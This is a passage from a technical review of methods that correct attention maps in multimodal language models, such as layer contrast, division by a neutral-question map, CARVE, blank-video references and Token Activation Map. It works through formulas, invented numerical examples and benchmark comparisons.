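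They found these "localisation heads" without using any boxes or outlines. Using 1,000 pairs of images and phrases, they first kept only the heads that gave at least 24 per cent of their attention to the image on average. Most heads fell below this threshold. For each remaining head, they marked every patch with above-average attention, grouped neighbouring marked patches into clusters *C<sub>i</sub>*, and computed the spatial entropy:

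$$H = -\sum_i P(C_i)\log P(C_i), \qquad P(C_i) = \frac{|C_i|}{\sum_k |C_k|}$$

The result is 0 if all marked patches form one cluster and grows as the patches scatter into more clusters. For each pair, they recorded the ten heads with the lowest values, then ranked heads by how often each appeared in this group. The ranking agreed with human outlines of the objects, with a rank correlation above 0.7 in every model.

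Marking patches this way also limits the influence of a sink. An isolated sink counts as one patch however much attention it receives, while in an average of the original weights it can count for more than the object.

The maps from three heads were enough to locate objects accurately. On the RefCOCO validation set, LLaVA-1.5-7B drew a correct box for 86.5 per cent of phrases, compared with 87.0 per cent for Shikra-7B, a model trained to draw boxes. When outlining objects, LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 70.3 with one head, 74.2 with three and 65.4 with five. If two extra heads can lower the score this much, an average over all 32 heads of a layer may be a poor guide to what its best heads highlight.

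Choosing the three most focused heads separately for each image, instead of using the same heads for every image, lowered the share of correct boxes in LLaVA-1.5-13B from 87.2 to 67.4 per cent. A head's attention can cluster tightly in the wrong place, so a focused map isn't necessarily relevant.

These results may explain why Yang and colleagues saw good maps in the sensitive heads of the middle layers but poor ones in the average of all heads near the end. Their comparison changes both the layer and the set of heads, so averaging could account for some of the apparent drift. Tracking the sensitive heads separately through the last layers would show how much.

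The tests of localisation heads measure how well their attention maps match boxes and outlines drawn by people, so they show only that the maps are plausible. To show that LLaVA-1.5-7B relies on heads 24 and 13 of layer 14 when it answers a question, someone would have to switch off those heads and check whether its answers change.

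## Subtracting an earlier layer's map from the last layer's

If an irrelevant patch is bright in both an early and a late attention map, subtracting the early map from the late one should remove it. Song and colleagues base a training-free correction, contrastive attention, on this idea. In their measurements on LLaVA-1.5, irrelevant regions stayed bright at every layer, while the region needed for the answer grew brighter with depth. The difference between the two maps should therefore show mainly the needed region, but this depends on which earlier map is used as the reference.

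### The method step by step

The model first processes the image and the question as usual, and the method collects the attention map of every layer. It compares the map of a late layer *k* with the map of each candidate layer *i* and picks the candidate with the largest Hellinger distance *H*, which is higher the less two maps overlap:

$$i^{*} = \arg\max_{i \in \mathcal{C}} H\left(A^{(i)}, A^{(k)}\right)$$

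Here *A*<sup>(*i*)</sup> is the map of layer *i* and 𝒞 is the set of candidate layers. The method then subtracts the chosen map from the late one:

$$IA = A^{(k)} - A^{(i^{*})}$$

A patch has a positive value if it gained attention between the two layers. The method cuts the patches with the highest values out of the original image and gives the model this cut-out together with the full image. The model generates its answer in this second pass. The method changes only the input, not the model's weights or attention formula.

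The second pass takes time, but choosing the layer adds little more because the first pass already produces all the maps. On GQA, ViCrop (the cropping method from *MLLMs Know Where to Look*) ran slightly faster than this method.

It is unclear which layer supplies the late map. Song and colleagues say it comes from the final layer, but they write *k* = 28. Layer 28 would be the final layer of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, whose language model has 28 layers, but LLaVA-1.5-7B has 32.

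The difference could matter because sinks may behave differently at the end of a model. Zhang, Martin and colleagues found that sinks collapsed in the last layer of nine of their ten models, so a map from that layer may need less correction than one from a few layers earlier. In *Seeing Right but Saying Wrong*, Song, Li and Yu (2026) show a final-layer map that needs no correction. They asked a LLaVA model about the colour of a helmet. The maps from layers 8, 16 and 24 were scattered, while the map from layer 32 highlighted the helmet. The model still answered "pink", although the helmet was white.

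### An example with six patches

This example uses invented numbers for an image of six patches to illustrate what the subtraction can do. One patch shows the target, one is a sink, and the other four are plain background. The table compares the late map with two possible reference maps, one with the same sink and one with evenly spread attention.

| | Late map | Reference with the sink | Change | Uniform reference | Change |
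|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 0.20 | 0.11 | +0.09 | 0.167 | +0.033 |
| Sink | 0.50 | 0.45 | +0.05 | 0.167 | +0.333 |
| Each other patch | 0.075 | 0.11 | −0.035 | 0.167 | −0.092 |
| Hellinger distance from the late map | | 0.12 | | 0.29 | |

Subtracting the reference that contains the sink makes the target the brightest patch. Subtracting the uniform reference lowers every patch by the same amount, so the sink stays the brightest. The selection rule picks the uniform reference because it is further from the late map, so the correction leaves the sink in place.

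This is more than an unlucky choice of numbers. For maps that sum to one, the Hellinger distance can be written as

$$H(p,q) = \sqrt{1 - \sum_j \sqrt{p_j\,q_j}}$$

A patch that is bright in both maps adds a lot to the sum, which reduces the distance. With the useful reference, the sink alone contributes 0.47 to a sum of 0.99. The rule selects the map that overlaps least with the late one, but subtraction can only cancel noise that the two maps share.

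### When subtraction cancels a sink

Let *p* be the late map and *q* the reference. The target *t* ends up above the sink *s* if it gained more attention, that is, if *p<sub>t</sub>* − *q<sub>t</sub>* is larger than *p<sub>s</sub>* − *q<sub>s</sub>*. Rearranged, the condition is

$$q_s - q_t > p_s - p_t$$

For subtraction to rank the target above the sink, the sink must exceed the target by more in the reference than in the late map. In the example, the gap is 0.34 in the useful reference and 0.30 in the late map, so the condition only just holds. If the reference gave the sink 0.40 and every other patch 0.12, the gap would be 0.28. Subtraction would then leave the sink with 0.10 and the target with 0.08, so the sink would again rank first.

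Real sinks leave even less room for error. Zhang, Martin and colleagues found an average of 3.9 visual sinks per image in Qwen3-VL-8B. At the layer where they were strongest, these sinks together held 66 per cent of the attention within the image, an average of about 17 per cent each. If one sink rises from 15 to 17 per cent between two layers while a small target doubles from 1 to 2 per cent, the sink gains more in absolute terms, even though the target's relative increase is far larger.

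Division is less sensitive to such differences. With the reference that gives the sink 0.40, the target's ratio is 0.20/0.12, or 1.67, and the sink's is 0.50/0.40, or 1.25, so the target still ranks first. With the uniform reference, division also fails, because the target's ratio is 1.2 and the sink's is 3.

The softmax explains the advantage of division. Suppose the sink's key adds a constant *b* to its match with the query in both maps. Its weight then contains the factor *e<sup>b</sup>* in both:

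$$p_s - q_s = e^{b}\left(\frac{u_s}{Z_p} - \frac{v_s}{Z_q}\right), \qquad \frac{p_s}{q_s} = \frac{u_s}{v_s}\cdot\frac{Z_q}{Z_p}$$

Here *u<sub>s</sub>* and *v<sub>s</sub>* are the unnormalised weights without the constant, and *Z<sub>p</sub>* and *Z<sub>q</sub>* are the totals that make each map sum to one. The factor, which is about 20 for *b* = 3, cancels in the ratio, but in the difference it multiplies any remaining mismatch between the maps.

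Fu, Huang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Bits, Not Boxes* that a shared constant of this kind can't change how the logarithm of the ratio ranks the patches within a single head. Their proof concerns two prompts in the same layer. Because the image comes first, both prompts attend to the same visual keys, and a part of the key that both queries match equally adds the same constant for each prompt. Two layers have different keys and queries, so a sink won't necessarily attract equal attention in both. The result also fails for maps averaged over heads, even within one layer.

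Subtraction can also remove the target. In the aircraft example, attention to the logo peaked near layer 20. Suppose a reference from that depth gives the target 0.30, the sink 0.40 and the other patches 0.075 each. Subtracting it from the late map in the table leaves the target at −0.10, the sink at +0.10 and the others at zero. A good reference therefore comes from a layer where the noise is already present but attention to the target is still low.

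Both maps also need to be on the same scale. Suppose an early layer gives 80 per cent of its attention to the image and a late one gives 5 per cent, with the same pattern in both. Without rescaling, subtraction would make every patch negative, and the patches brightest in both maps would end up lowest. The general form of the Hellinger distance, which sums the squared differences between the weights' square roots, would also be 0.47 rather than zero, even though the patterns are identical. The rule could therefore pick a layer merely because it gives the image more attention.

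### Are the sinks already there at layer 2?

When Song and colleagues let the rule choose from all layers, it picked layer 2 far more often than any other layer on every benchmark. On DocVQA, a benchmark of questions about scanned documents, it picked layer 2 for over 86 per cent of samples. In the aircraft example, attention in the first layer was almost uniform. If that is typical, layer 2's map usually differs from the late map even more than a nearly uniform map does.

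A map can be that distant because it gives little attention to the patches that are bright in the late map. The sinks would then remain after the subtraction, as they do with a uniform reference. But a map can also be distant because it has a much stronger version of the same sink. In the six-patch example, a reference with 0.95 on the sink and 0.01 on each of the other five patches has a Hellinger distance of 0.40 from the late map, so the rule would select it over the uniform one. Subtracting it lowers the sink to −0.45 and leaves the target with the highest value, +0.19. The selection rule can therefore work well if layer 2 already has strong sinks.

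Evidence on LLaVA-1.5-7B suggests that layer 2's attention map does not yet contain the sinks that depend on massive activations. These activations form mainly in layer 2's feed-forward network, which runs after that layer's attention step, so the sinks would first appear in layer 3's map.

This conclusion depends on how each paper numbers the layers. *Seeing Right but Saying Wrong*, which shares authors with the contrast method's paper, calls LLaVA's final layer number 32, which suggests that both papers count from 1. If the layer-2 result counts from 0 instead, it refers to the third layer, where the sinks should be present. This difference could determine whether the reference contains the noise that the method is meant to remove.

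Other models may differ. Zhang, Martin and colleagues found that sinks in the Qwen3-based models appeared near the middle layers, so a reference from layer 2 would lack them. Their main sink measurements don't cover layer 2, because they left out the first quarter of each model's layers, which locate targets poorly.

Artefacts from high-norm tokens and fixed position preferences should already exist by then, however the layers are numbered, so subtracting an early map could weaken them even if it doesn't affect the sinks. The irrelevant regions that stayed bright at every layer of LLaVA-1.5 also support using an early layer as the reference. But an average over those regions doesn't show whether the same patches are bright in both layer 2 and the late layer, or whether they are bright enough for the subtraction to cancel them.

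### Restricting the choice of layer

Song and colleagues tried four sets of candidate layers: all layers, layers before 16, layers after 17, and the fusion layers, where removing the visual tokens sharply lowers accuracy. The fusion layers did best, layers before 16 did better than all layers, and layers after 17 did poorly.

They explain the poor result by saying that late layers have already combined the image with the text. This agrees with the example in which the reference had already found the target. A late reference may contain the right sinks, but subtracting it can also remove the useful part of the map.

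The advantage of the early layers over the full set is harder to explain. When layer 2 is the most distant of all layers, it is also the most distant of those before layer 16, so both sets give the same reference and the same cut-out. This happens for more than 86 per cent of DocVQA samples. Any difference in accuracy must come from the remaining samples, where the rule may have picked a late layer from the full set.

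The same reasoning applies to the fusion layers if layer 2 is one of them. Song and colleagues imply that it is by saying that the unrestricted rule favours fusion layers. In that case, restricting the choice mostly prevents a few bad picks. If layer 2 is not a fusion layer, the best results came from references closer to the late map than the rule's first choice, which would be evidence against choosing the most distant map. Measuring accuracy with one fixed reference layer at a time would show whether distance helps at all.

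### Accuracy on seven benchmarks

Song and colleagues compared contrastive attention with several other training-free methods. DoLa contrasts the output scores of early and late layers, and OPERA discourages the model from relying too heavily on a few tokens during generation. The table gives average accuracy over seven benchmarks.

| Model | Uncorrected | DoLa | OPERA | ViCrop | Contrastive attention |
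|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 56.34 | 57.10 | 58.11 | 57.60 | 59.16 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 66.22 | 66.42 | 67.73 | 67.40 | 68.65 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 75.15 | 75.84 | 76.89 | 77.29 | 77.66 |

Contrastive attention had the highest average for each model and beat the uncorrected model on all 21 individual scores. Its lead over ViCrop was 1.56 points for LLaVA and 1.25 for LLaVA-NeXT, but only 0.37 for Qwen2.5-VL. ViCrop also gives the model a piece of the image to process again, so much of the gain over the uncorrected model may come from the extra piece rather than from how contrastive attention selects it.

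Other corrections scored higher than contrastive attention in some tests. With LLaVA, OPERA scored 27.45 on DocVQA, against 26.98 for contrastive attention. With LLaVA-NeXT, ViCrop scored higher on VQAv2 (81.40 against 80.66) and on MMBench, a broad multiple-choice test (65.60 against 65.48). With Qwen2.5-VL, contrastive attention scored 91.27 on DocVQA, the lowest of all the corrections tested, while ViCrop scored 92.39.

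The pattern of gains isn't clear evidence of better vision. For LLaVA and LLaVA-NeXT, the largest improvement was on OKVQA, whose questions need knowledge from outside the image. LLaVA gained 3.83 points on it, compared with 2.65 on TextVQA and 2.41 on DocVQA, where small print makes a closer view more obviously useful. A clearer view of an object could still help the model recall facts about it, so this pattern is only a reason for caution.

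The 2.51-point accuracy gain on Qwen2.5-VL is also hard to attribute to removing sinks. Zhang, Martin and colleagues found that visual sinks held only 2 per cent of the attention within the image in InternVL3-8B, whose language model is Qwen2.5. They did not test Qwen2.5-VL, but if its sinks are equally weak, the correction had little sink attention to remove.

### How stable the comparisons are

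*Seeing Right but Saying Wrong* reports results on many of the same tests, which gives an idea of how much the numbers vary. Like contrastive attention, its method uses the Hellinger distance to choose an earlier layer, but it takes the difference between the two layers' output scores and leaves the image unchanged.

Both papers report a TextVQA score of about 72.0 for LLaVA-NeXT without any correction, which *Seeing Right but Saying Wrong* lists as LLaVA-1.6-7B. With DoLa, Song and colleagues report 72.11 in their paper on contrastive attention, but *Seeing Right but Saying Wrong* reports 77.30. Contrastive attention scored 75.80, which is higher than the first DoLa score but lower than the second.

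The averages show the same problem. Over the six benchmarks the papers share, contrastive attention averaged 69.18 with LLaVA-NeXT, while DoLa averaged 69.23 in *Seeing Right but Saying Wrong*, starting from almost the same uncorrected scores. Different DoLa settings could explain this, but then the apparent advantage of contrastive attention depends on how carefully DoLa was tuned.

Even the uncorrected scores for Qwen2.5-VL differ between the two papers. The model scored 48.74 on OKVQA in the paper on contrastive attention and 59.42 in *Seeing Right but Saying Wrong*, which used the 7B version. This gap of 10.68 points is about three times the 3.62 points that contrastive attention added. On VizWiz, TextVQA and DocVQA, the gap also exceeds the gain. Differences in model size, prompts or scoring might explain the gaps without affecting comparisons within one paper, but they make small gains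 hard to interpret.

One row of the comparison may mix two model sizes. Contrastive decoding, which both papers include, subtracts a smaller model's output scores from a larger model's. The paper on contrastive attention lists results for this method with LLaVA, whose uncorrected results mostly match those of LLaVA-1.5-7B. But four of the contrastive-decoding results match, to two decimal places, those in *Seeing Right but Saying Wrong* for LLaVA-1.5-13B. *Seeing Right but Saying Wrong* could not apply the method to the 7B model because that model served as the smaller of the two. A mix-up would affect the comparison with contrastive decoding but not the gain over the uncorrected model.

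### Later versions and a related test

Song and colleagues posted the first version of their paper on 13 January 2026 and published it in June at CVPR, a computer vision conference. They still promise in the published abstract to release the code, but no public repository or direct replication appears to exist. Other researchers would have to guess which late layer to use for LLaVA, and that choice may affect the result.

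The closest independent test is a baseline in Fu and colleagues, who cite DoLa as its inspiration. It takes the map at 87.5 per cent of a model's depth (layer 28 in a 32-layer model) and compares it with the earlier candidate farthest from it by Hellinger distance. Fu and colleagues tested it alongside other maps on six models, including LLaVA-1.5-7B, and measured pointing accuracy, the share of questions for which the brightest patch lies on the relevant object.

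The best baseline without labelled calibration divided the map for the question by the map for a generic instruction. It pointed correctly for 66.4 per cent of questions on COCO photographs and 62.6 per cent on RefCOCO, so the layer contrast did no better than that on either set. A patch picked at random would be right 19.6 per cent of the time on COCO and 23.4 per cent on RefCOCO.

Unlike contrastive attention, the baseline uses the absolute difference between the maps, so a patch that lost attention counts as much as one that gained it. With the uniform reference in the six-patch example, each background patch would score 0.092 and the target only 0.033, so the target would rank last. With the signed difference, it ranks second. The baseline's result is a reason for caution about contrasting layers by absolute difference, but it isn't a fair test of the original formula.

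### What the accuracy scores can't show

Song and colleagues did not compare their cut-out with one made of random patches, so part of the gain could come simply from giving the model more image to process. They also did not compare it with a cut-out based on the late map alone. That comparison would directly test whether the subtraction helps, since subtracting a nearly uniform reference selects almost the same patches as subtracting nothing.

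A cut-out can help even if the subtraction fails. In the six-patch example with the uniform reference, the sink ranks first in the corrected map and the target second. If the method keeps two patches, the model gets the target along with a useless piece of background, so accuracy could rise even though the brightest patch is still an artefact.

Fu and colleagues found something similar when they cropped images with ordinary attention maps, averaged over all heads and layers. On COCO, the brightest patch in these maps fell on the right object for only 22.1 per cent of questions, barely more often than a random patch. On TextVQA, crops based on the same kind of map still raised the average accuracy of four models from 56.4 to 63.2 per cent. ViCrop, using all layers, reached 62.3 per cent.

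The result was different on V\*, a benchmark with small targets in large photographs. Only 17 per cent of the crops based on average attention contained every target, and accuracy rose from 44.2 to 44.7 per cent. With ViCrop, 36 per cent of the crops contained every target, and accuracy rose to 48.1 per cent. V\* therefore separates good maps from poor ones better than TextVQA does. Song and colleagues tested contrastive attention on TextVQA but not on V\*.

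They could have measured localisation with the needed and irrelevant regions they had already marked for TextVQA. Comparing the attention on these regions before and after the subtraction would show whether the artefacts fade and whether attention on the needed region remains. It would also show whether a reference from layer 2 works better or worse than one from a later fusion layer.

Even a good localisation score would show only that the corrected map is plausible. Checking whether the answer depends on the highlighted patches would take a deletion test, which covers the patches with the highest values and compares how often the answer changes with how often it changes when random regions of equal size are covered. The test would also need a specified answer to explain, because the map comes from the first pass, when the model has only the original image, while the accuracy scores come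 from answers written after the model has also received the cut-out.

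## Comparing with a neutral question, a blank image or earlier words

Other corrections run the model a second time, usually with a different question or image, and compare the two attention maps from the same layer. If only the question changes, the keys of LLaVA-1.5's visual tokens stay the same, so dividing one map by the other can cancel a sink more reliably than dividing maps from two different layers.

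### Dividing by the map for a neutral question

ViCrop, the cropping method of Zhang and colleagues, uses this division:

$$A_{\text{rel}}(x,q) = \frac{A(x,q)}{A(x,q')}$$

Here *x* is the image, *q* is the question and *q′* is the instruction "Write a general description of the image." Both maps show attention from the answer's first token, averaged over heads. A value of 3 means that a patch receives three times as much attention with *q* as with *q′*.

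Zhang and colleagues used a small set of TextVQA questions to choose layer 14 for LLaVA-1.5 and layer 15 for InstructBLIP, counting from 0. The choice mattered little, since averaging the corrected maps of all layers instead changed accuracy on TextVQA from 55.2 to 55.5 per cent for LLaVA-1.5 and from 45.4 to 44.4 per cent for InstructBLIP.

ViCrop turns the map into a crop by sliding windows of several sizes over the image and finding the position where each window has the highest total map value. It keeps the window whose total most exceeds those at neighbouring positions. The model then receives this crop, resized to its input resolution, along with the full image.

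An experiment with hand-drawn boxes shows how much a good crop can help. When the text containing the answer covered less than 0.5 per cent of the image, a crop around the box raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy from 39.4 to 70.0 per cent. When the text covered at least 5 per cent, the crop raised accuracy only from 50.7 to 57.0 per cent.

The next table shows accuracy before and after cropping, where ViCrop selected the crop automatically. The first four benchmarks depend more on small details than the last two.

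| Benchmark | LLaVA-1.5-7B | InstructBLIP-7B |
|---|---|---|
| TextVQA | 47.8 → 55.2 | 33.5 → 45.4 |
| V\* | 42.4 → 62.3 | 35.6 → 42.4 |
| POPE | 85.3 → 87.3 | 84.9 → 86.6 |
| DocVQA | 16.0 → 19.6 | 9.2 → 10.0 |
| GQA | 60.5 → 61.0 | 49.4 → 49.8 |
| VQAv2 | 75.6 → 76.5 | 76.3 → 76.8 |

Of LLaVA-1.5's 19.9-point gain on V\*, 14.7 points come from an extra step for large photographs. ViCrop cuts them into blocks smaller than 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, computes a map for each block and joins the maps. Without this step, accuracy rose only to 47.6 per cent.

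The neutral question may not be necessary for these gains. A second version of ViCrop omits it and multiplies each attention weight by its gradient, which measures how much a higher weight would raise the probability of the model's preferred answer. Negative gradients count as zero. With LLaVA-1.5, this version scored slightly higher than the first on TextVQA (56.1 per cent) and lower on V\* (57.1 per cent). Fu and colleagues' crops from ordinary attention maps showed the same pattern. Both versions of ViCrop select a single region, and Zhang and colleagues found that they helped less with counting and with relations between objects.

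### A model of signal and noise

Ge, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Focusing by Contrastive Attention*, offer a mathematical justification for the division. Their method, CARVE, treats the attention to patch *i* under question *Q* as a product:

$$A_i^{(Q)} = v_i\,s_i$$

The factor *v<sub>i</sub>*, which they call visual noise, is the attention the patch attracts because of the image itself. The factor *s<sub>i</sub>* is the signal the question adds. They assume that a general instruction *G* favours no patch, so its signal is 1 everywhere and its map shows only the noise, *A<sub>i</sub>*<sup>(*G*)</sup> = *v<sub>i</sub>*.

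CARVE estimates the signal by minimising

$$J(\hat{s}) = \sum_i \left(\hat{s}_i A_i^{(G)} - A_i^{(Q)}\right)^2 + \lambda \sum_i \hat{s}_i^2 A_i^{(G)}$$

The first sum is small when the estimated signal, multiplied by the noise, reproduces the map for the question. The second penalises large estimates, and the positive number *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. At the minimum, the derivative for each patch is zero:

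$$2A_i^{(G)}\left(\hat{s}_i A_i^{(G)} - A_i^{(Q)}\right) + 2\lambda \hat{s}_i A_i^{(G)} = 0$$

Dividing by 2*A<sub>i</sub>*<sup>(*G*)</sup> and solving for the estimate gives

$$\hat{s}_i = \frac{A_i^{(Q)}}{A_i^{(G)} + \lambda} = \frac{v_i\,s_i}{v_i + \lambda}$$

This is close to *s<sub>i</sub>* if *v<sub>i</sub>* is much larger than *λ*. With *λ* = 0, it is the same formula as ViCrop's.

Ge and colleagues prove that every attention map has a unique decomposition of this kind. Their proof takes the neutral map as the noise and the ratio of the two maps as the signal, which would work for any two maps with positive values. The algebra is correct, but it can't show that dividing the maps separates signal from noise. The argument rests on the assumption that the neutral map contains no signal.

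That assumption is doubtful, because a model that is about to describe a photograph of a dog is likely to attend to the dog. Ge and colleagues bound the error for small violations. If the neutral signal differs from 1 by at most *δ*, the error is at most *δ*/(1 − *δ*) times the largest signal value, which is 11 per cent for *δ* = 0.1 and 100 per cent for *δ* = 0.5. If the neutral instruction triples the attention to the dog, *δ* is 2 and the bound no longer applies. The estimated signal at the dog is then a third of the true one, so the dog may barely stand out even when the question is about it.

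The condition on *λ* is also hard to meet, because attention weights are small. If 576 visual tokens share 20 per cent of the attention, the average weight is 0.00035. If *λ* is much larger than the weights, the denominator is nearly the same for every patch, and the corrected map ranks the patches in the same order as the original.

### What CARVE gains

CARVE combines the corrected maps from layers 20 to 25 and keeps the pixels with the highest values. It masks the rest of the image, then crops and enlarges what remains. The model answers from this new image alone, whereas ViCrop also supplies the original. The table shows accuracy before and after CARVE, using attention from the last answer token.

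| Model | A-OKVQA | POPE | V\* | TextVQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 71.5 → 78.2 | 83.6 → 89.0 | 38.7 → 66.5 | 47.8 → 58.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 75.7 → 76.9 | 84.6 → 90.7 | 42.4 → 74.3 | 57.1 → 61.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 73.0 → 79.2 | 86.9 → 88.4 | 50.3 → 57.1 | 72.8 → 76.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 75.0 → 78.3 | 87.0 → 89.7 | 50.8 → 59.7 | 75.0 → 81.9 |

Ge and colleagues advertise an improvement of up to 75 per cent. This is the relative gain of LLaVA-1.5-13B on V\*, where accuracy rose by 31.9 points, or about 61 more correct answers out of 191.

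CARVE beat ViCrop on TextVQA with LLaVA-1.5-7B, by 58.2 to 55.2 per cent. The reason is unclear because the two methods differ in so many ways. The choice of layers clearly matters for CARVE, because maps from layers 10 to 15 raised accuracy only to 49.2 per cent. There is also no comparison with a mask based on the undivided map, which would show how much the neutral question contributes.

The last answer token usually gave better results than the first, but using it complicates the comparison of maps. The neutral instruction's last token ends a description, while the question's may end a one-word answer. The two maps can therefore differ because the model is at different stages of writing.

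A test of five neutral prompts suggests that they are not equally neutral. On 1,000 TextVQA questions, Qwen2.5-VL-3B scored 72.4 per cent without CARVE and 77.2 per cent when CARVE used the same instruction as ViCrop. With the other four prompts, such as "What do you see in this image?", it scored between 74.8 and 75.8 per cent. If every prompt produced a map of pure noise, the wording should make little difference. Ge and colleagues also chose the prompt partly for its accuracy on a benchmark they used for evaluation.

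### Comparing with a blank video

Another way to change the input is to keep the question and remove the image content. In *MLLMs Know When Before Speaking*, Du, Duan and colleagues (2026) do this with videos to help models find when an event happens. Their attention map is a curve with one value per frame, taken while the model reads the question. They use only the five heads whose access to the video mattered most for accuracy, which they found by blocking each head's access in turn.

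The curve often has a peak at the start of the clip that has nothing to do with the event. In their example, the peak is still there when every pixel of the video is set to zero, so the content of the clip can't be its cause. To remove it, Du and colleagues run the blank video with the same question, smooth both curves and scale each to sum to one. The corrected value of frame *j* is

$$s_j = \max\left(a_j^{+}\log\frac{a_j^{+}}{a_j^{-}},\,0\right)$$

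where *a*<sup>+</sup> is the curve for the real video and *a*<sup>−</sup> the curve for the blank one. A frame that receives no more attention than in the blank video gets a value of zero. The method then cuts the video to the interval with high values and asks the model again, unless the first answer already looks reliable.

Du and colleagues also tested the method without the blank video. The table shows the average overlap between predicted and true intervals for Qwen3-VL-8B, as a percentage.

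| Benchmark | Original model | Cut without blank reference | Cut with blank reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| QVHighlights-TimeLens | 59.4 | 60.4 | 61.9 |
| Charades-TimeLens | 48.2 | 48.6 | 49.5 |
| ActivityNet-TimeLens | 46.9 | 47.5 | 48.2 |

The blank reference supplied more than half of the gain on each benchmark, though the gains are small. ViCrop and CARVE lack this kind of direct comparison. Most of the improvement doesn't come from a sharper view of the remaining frames. The score on QVHighlights-TimeLens was still 61.4 when the number of visual tokens per frame stayed about the same after the cut.

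### Subtraction, division and references near zero

Subtraction can leave a strong sink with the highest value, and division can inflate the value of a patch whose reference value is tiny, as in the example with the average map. The table uses invented weights to compare subtraction, division and two other ways to combine the same two maps. The last column uses the formula from the blank-video method.

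| Patch | Question | Reference | Difference | Ratio | Ratio with *λ* = 0.001 | Weighted logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 0.0120 | 0.0030 | 0.0090 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 0.0166 |
| Sink | 0.1000 | 0.0900 | 0.0100 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.0105 |
| Empty corner | 0.0002 | 0.00001 | 0.0002 | 20.0 | 0.2 | 0.0006 |

Subtraction ranks the sink first, while division ranks the empty corner first. The corner's ratio is 20, although it receives only 0.02 per cent of the attention.

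Adding *λ* to the denominator fixes this example because *λ* is 100 times the corner's reference value. The protection therefore works exactly where the condition in CARVE's proof fails. If *λ* is too large, the original problem returns. With *λ* = 0.1, for example, the sink scores 0.53 and the target 0.12.

The weighted logarithm also ranks the target first, because multiplying by the original weight keeps the corner's score low. But it protects less against sinks than a plain ratio does. If the sink's weight rose to 0.12, its score would be 0.035, twice the target's, while its ratio would still be only 1.3.

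ViCrop's formula contains no *λ*, and adding up the values in a window doesn't always solve the problem. Suppose each window covers 64 patches, most with a ratio of 1. A window where the target fills four patches with a ratio of 4 totals 76. A window with a single corner patch at 20 totals 83, so at that window size ViCrop would place the crop on the corner.

### Removing what earlier words explain

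Earlier words in the answer can also serve as the reference. When Qwen2-VL-2B wrote "fork" in a caption, the map for that word also highlighted the plate the model had mentioned earlier. *Token Activation Map to Visually Explain Multimodal LLMs* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) corrects such maps by subtracting the part that earlier words account for.

These are not attention maps. The value of a patch shows how well its final vector in the language model matches the output vector for the word:

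$$A_i = \max(F w_i,\,0)$$

*F* stacks the final vectors of the visual tokens, and *w<sub>i</sub>* is the vector the model uses to score word *i* as its next output. An attention sink is bright in this map only if its final vector matches *w<sub>i</sub>*.

Token Activation Map (TAM) combines the maps of all earlier text tokens, including those in the question, into one reference:

$$E_i = \frac{\sum_{k<i} r_{ik} A_k}{\sum_{k<i} r_{ik} + \varepsilon}$$

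The weight *r<sub>ik</sub>* measures how well the final vector of text token *k* matches word *i*. It is zero for negative matches and for earlier occurrences of the same token. The small constant *ε* prevents division by zero. TAM then subtracts *s<sub>i</sub>E<sub>i</sub>*, where the factor *s<sub>i</sub>* makes the squared remainder as small as possible. Li and colleagues find it numerically, but it also has an exact formula:

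$$s_i = \frac{A_i \cdot E_i}{E_i \cdot E_i}$$

Suppose the map for "fork" has the value 6 at the fork, 5 at the plate and 1 on the tablecloth, and the reference has 1, 5 and 1 at the same places. Then *s* is 32/27, or about 1.19. The subtraction leaves 4.8 at the fork and negative values elsewhere, which TAM sets to zero.

The same calculation can almost erase the object from the map. If "silver" comes before "fork" in the caption, the reference may be 5 at the fork and 1 at each of the other two places. For a "fork" map of 6, 1 and 1, *s* is again 1.19, but only 0.07 remains at the fork. TAM therefore shows what a word adds to the earlier ones, which can be much less than the model needed to produce the word.

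Before setting negative values to zero, TAM applies a filter to remove isolated bright patches. It sorts the nine values in each 3 by 3 window and averages them, giving the most weight to those closest to the median. If the filter's weights sum to one, a patch with a value of 10 surrounded by eight patches with a value of 1 drops to about 1.05. The filter would also remove an object that fills only one patch.

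Li and colleagues tested both steps with Qwen2-VL-2B on photographs from COCO, using two percentage scores. The first, object overlap, compares the map for a noun with a human-drawn outline of the object. The second measures how much of the map stays dark for words such as "the" and "and".

| Version | Object overlap | Dark area for function words |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 21.2 | 51.9 |
| Subtraction only | 22.4 | 69.0 |
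| Filter only | 24.8 | 43.3 |
| Both | 27.4 | 68.4 |

The subtraction mainly cleans up function words. On its own, it improved object overlap by only 1.2 points, compared with 3.6 for the filter. Weighting all earlier words equally while keeping the filter gave a slightly better object overlap of 27.8 per cent, but the dark area fell to 49.9 per cent.

Li and colleagues call the subtraction "estimated causal inference", but it does not change the model's input. As a check, they replaced a word's map with that of a random earlier word, and object overlap fell to 6.2 per cent. This confirms that the maps of different words differ, but not that the highlighted patches caused the word. They decided against deletion tests because masking parts of the image changes the text the model writes, so their scores measure only plausibility.

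### What each reference cancels

Comparing an attention map with one from a neutral question cancels whatever draws attention in that image regardless of the prompt, including sinks and high-norm tokens in an empty sky. Comparing it with the map from a blank image cancels patterns that the architecture produces without any content, such as a peak at the first frame or extra attention to the bottom rows. Comparison with an average map over many images targets much the same patterns. The high-norm tokens in the sky would probably remain after a comparison with a blank image, because their position depends on the picture.

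Neither reference cancels noise that the question itself causes. Suppose someone asks about the small cup beside the red plate, and the model also attends to the plate and to every other cup. The neutral instruction mentions no cups and the blank image contains none, so both references have low attention there. Dividing by either one then brightens the plate and the wrong cups along with the right one. TAM could remove the plate, since "plate" is an earlier word with its own map, but the map for "cup" may highlight the right cup as well as the wrong ones.

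Each reference can also remove something useful:

| Reference | What it may wrongly remove |
|---|---|
| Neutral question | The main subject, if the model also attends to it when describing the image |
| Blank image | A position named in the question, such as "top left", if the model attends there even without content |
| Earlier words | An object that the question or the answer has already mentioned |

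Subtracting the maps of earlier words is riskiest when the answer is short. If the question is "What colour is the fork?", the map for the answer "silver" should highlight the fork, but TAM may subtract the map for "fork" because that word is in the question.

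## Correcting attention or outputs across layers during generation

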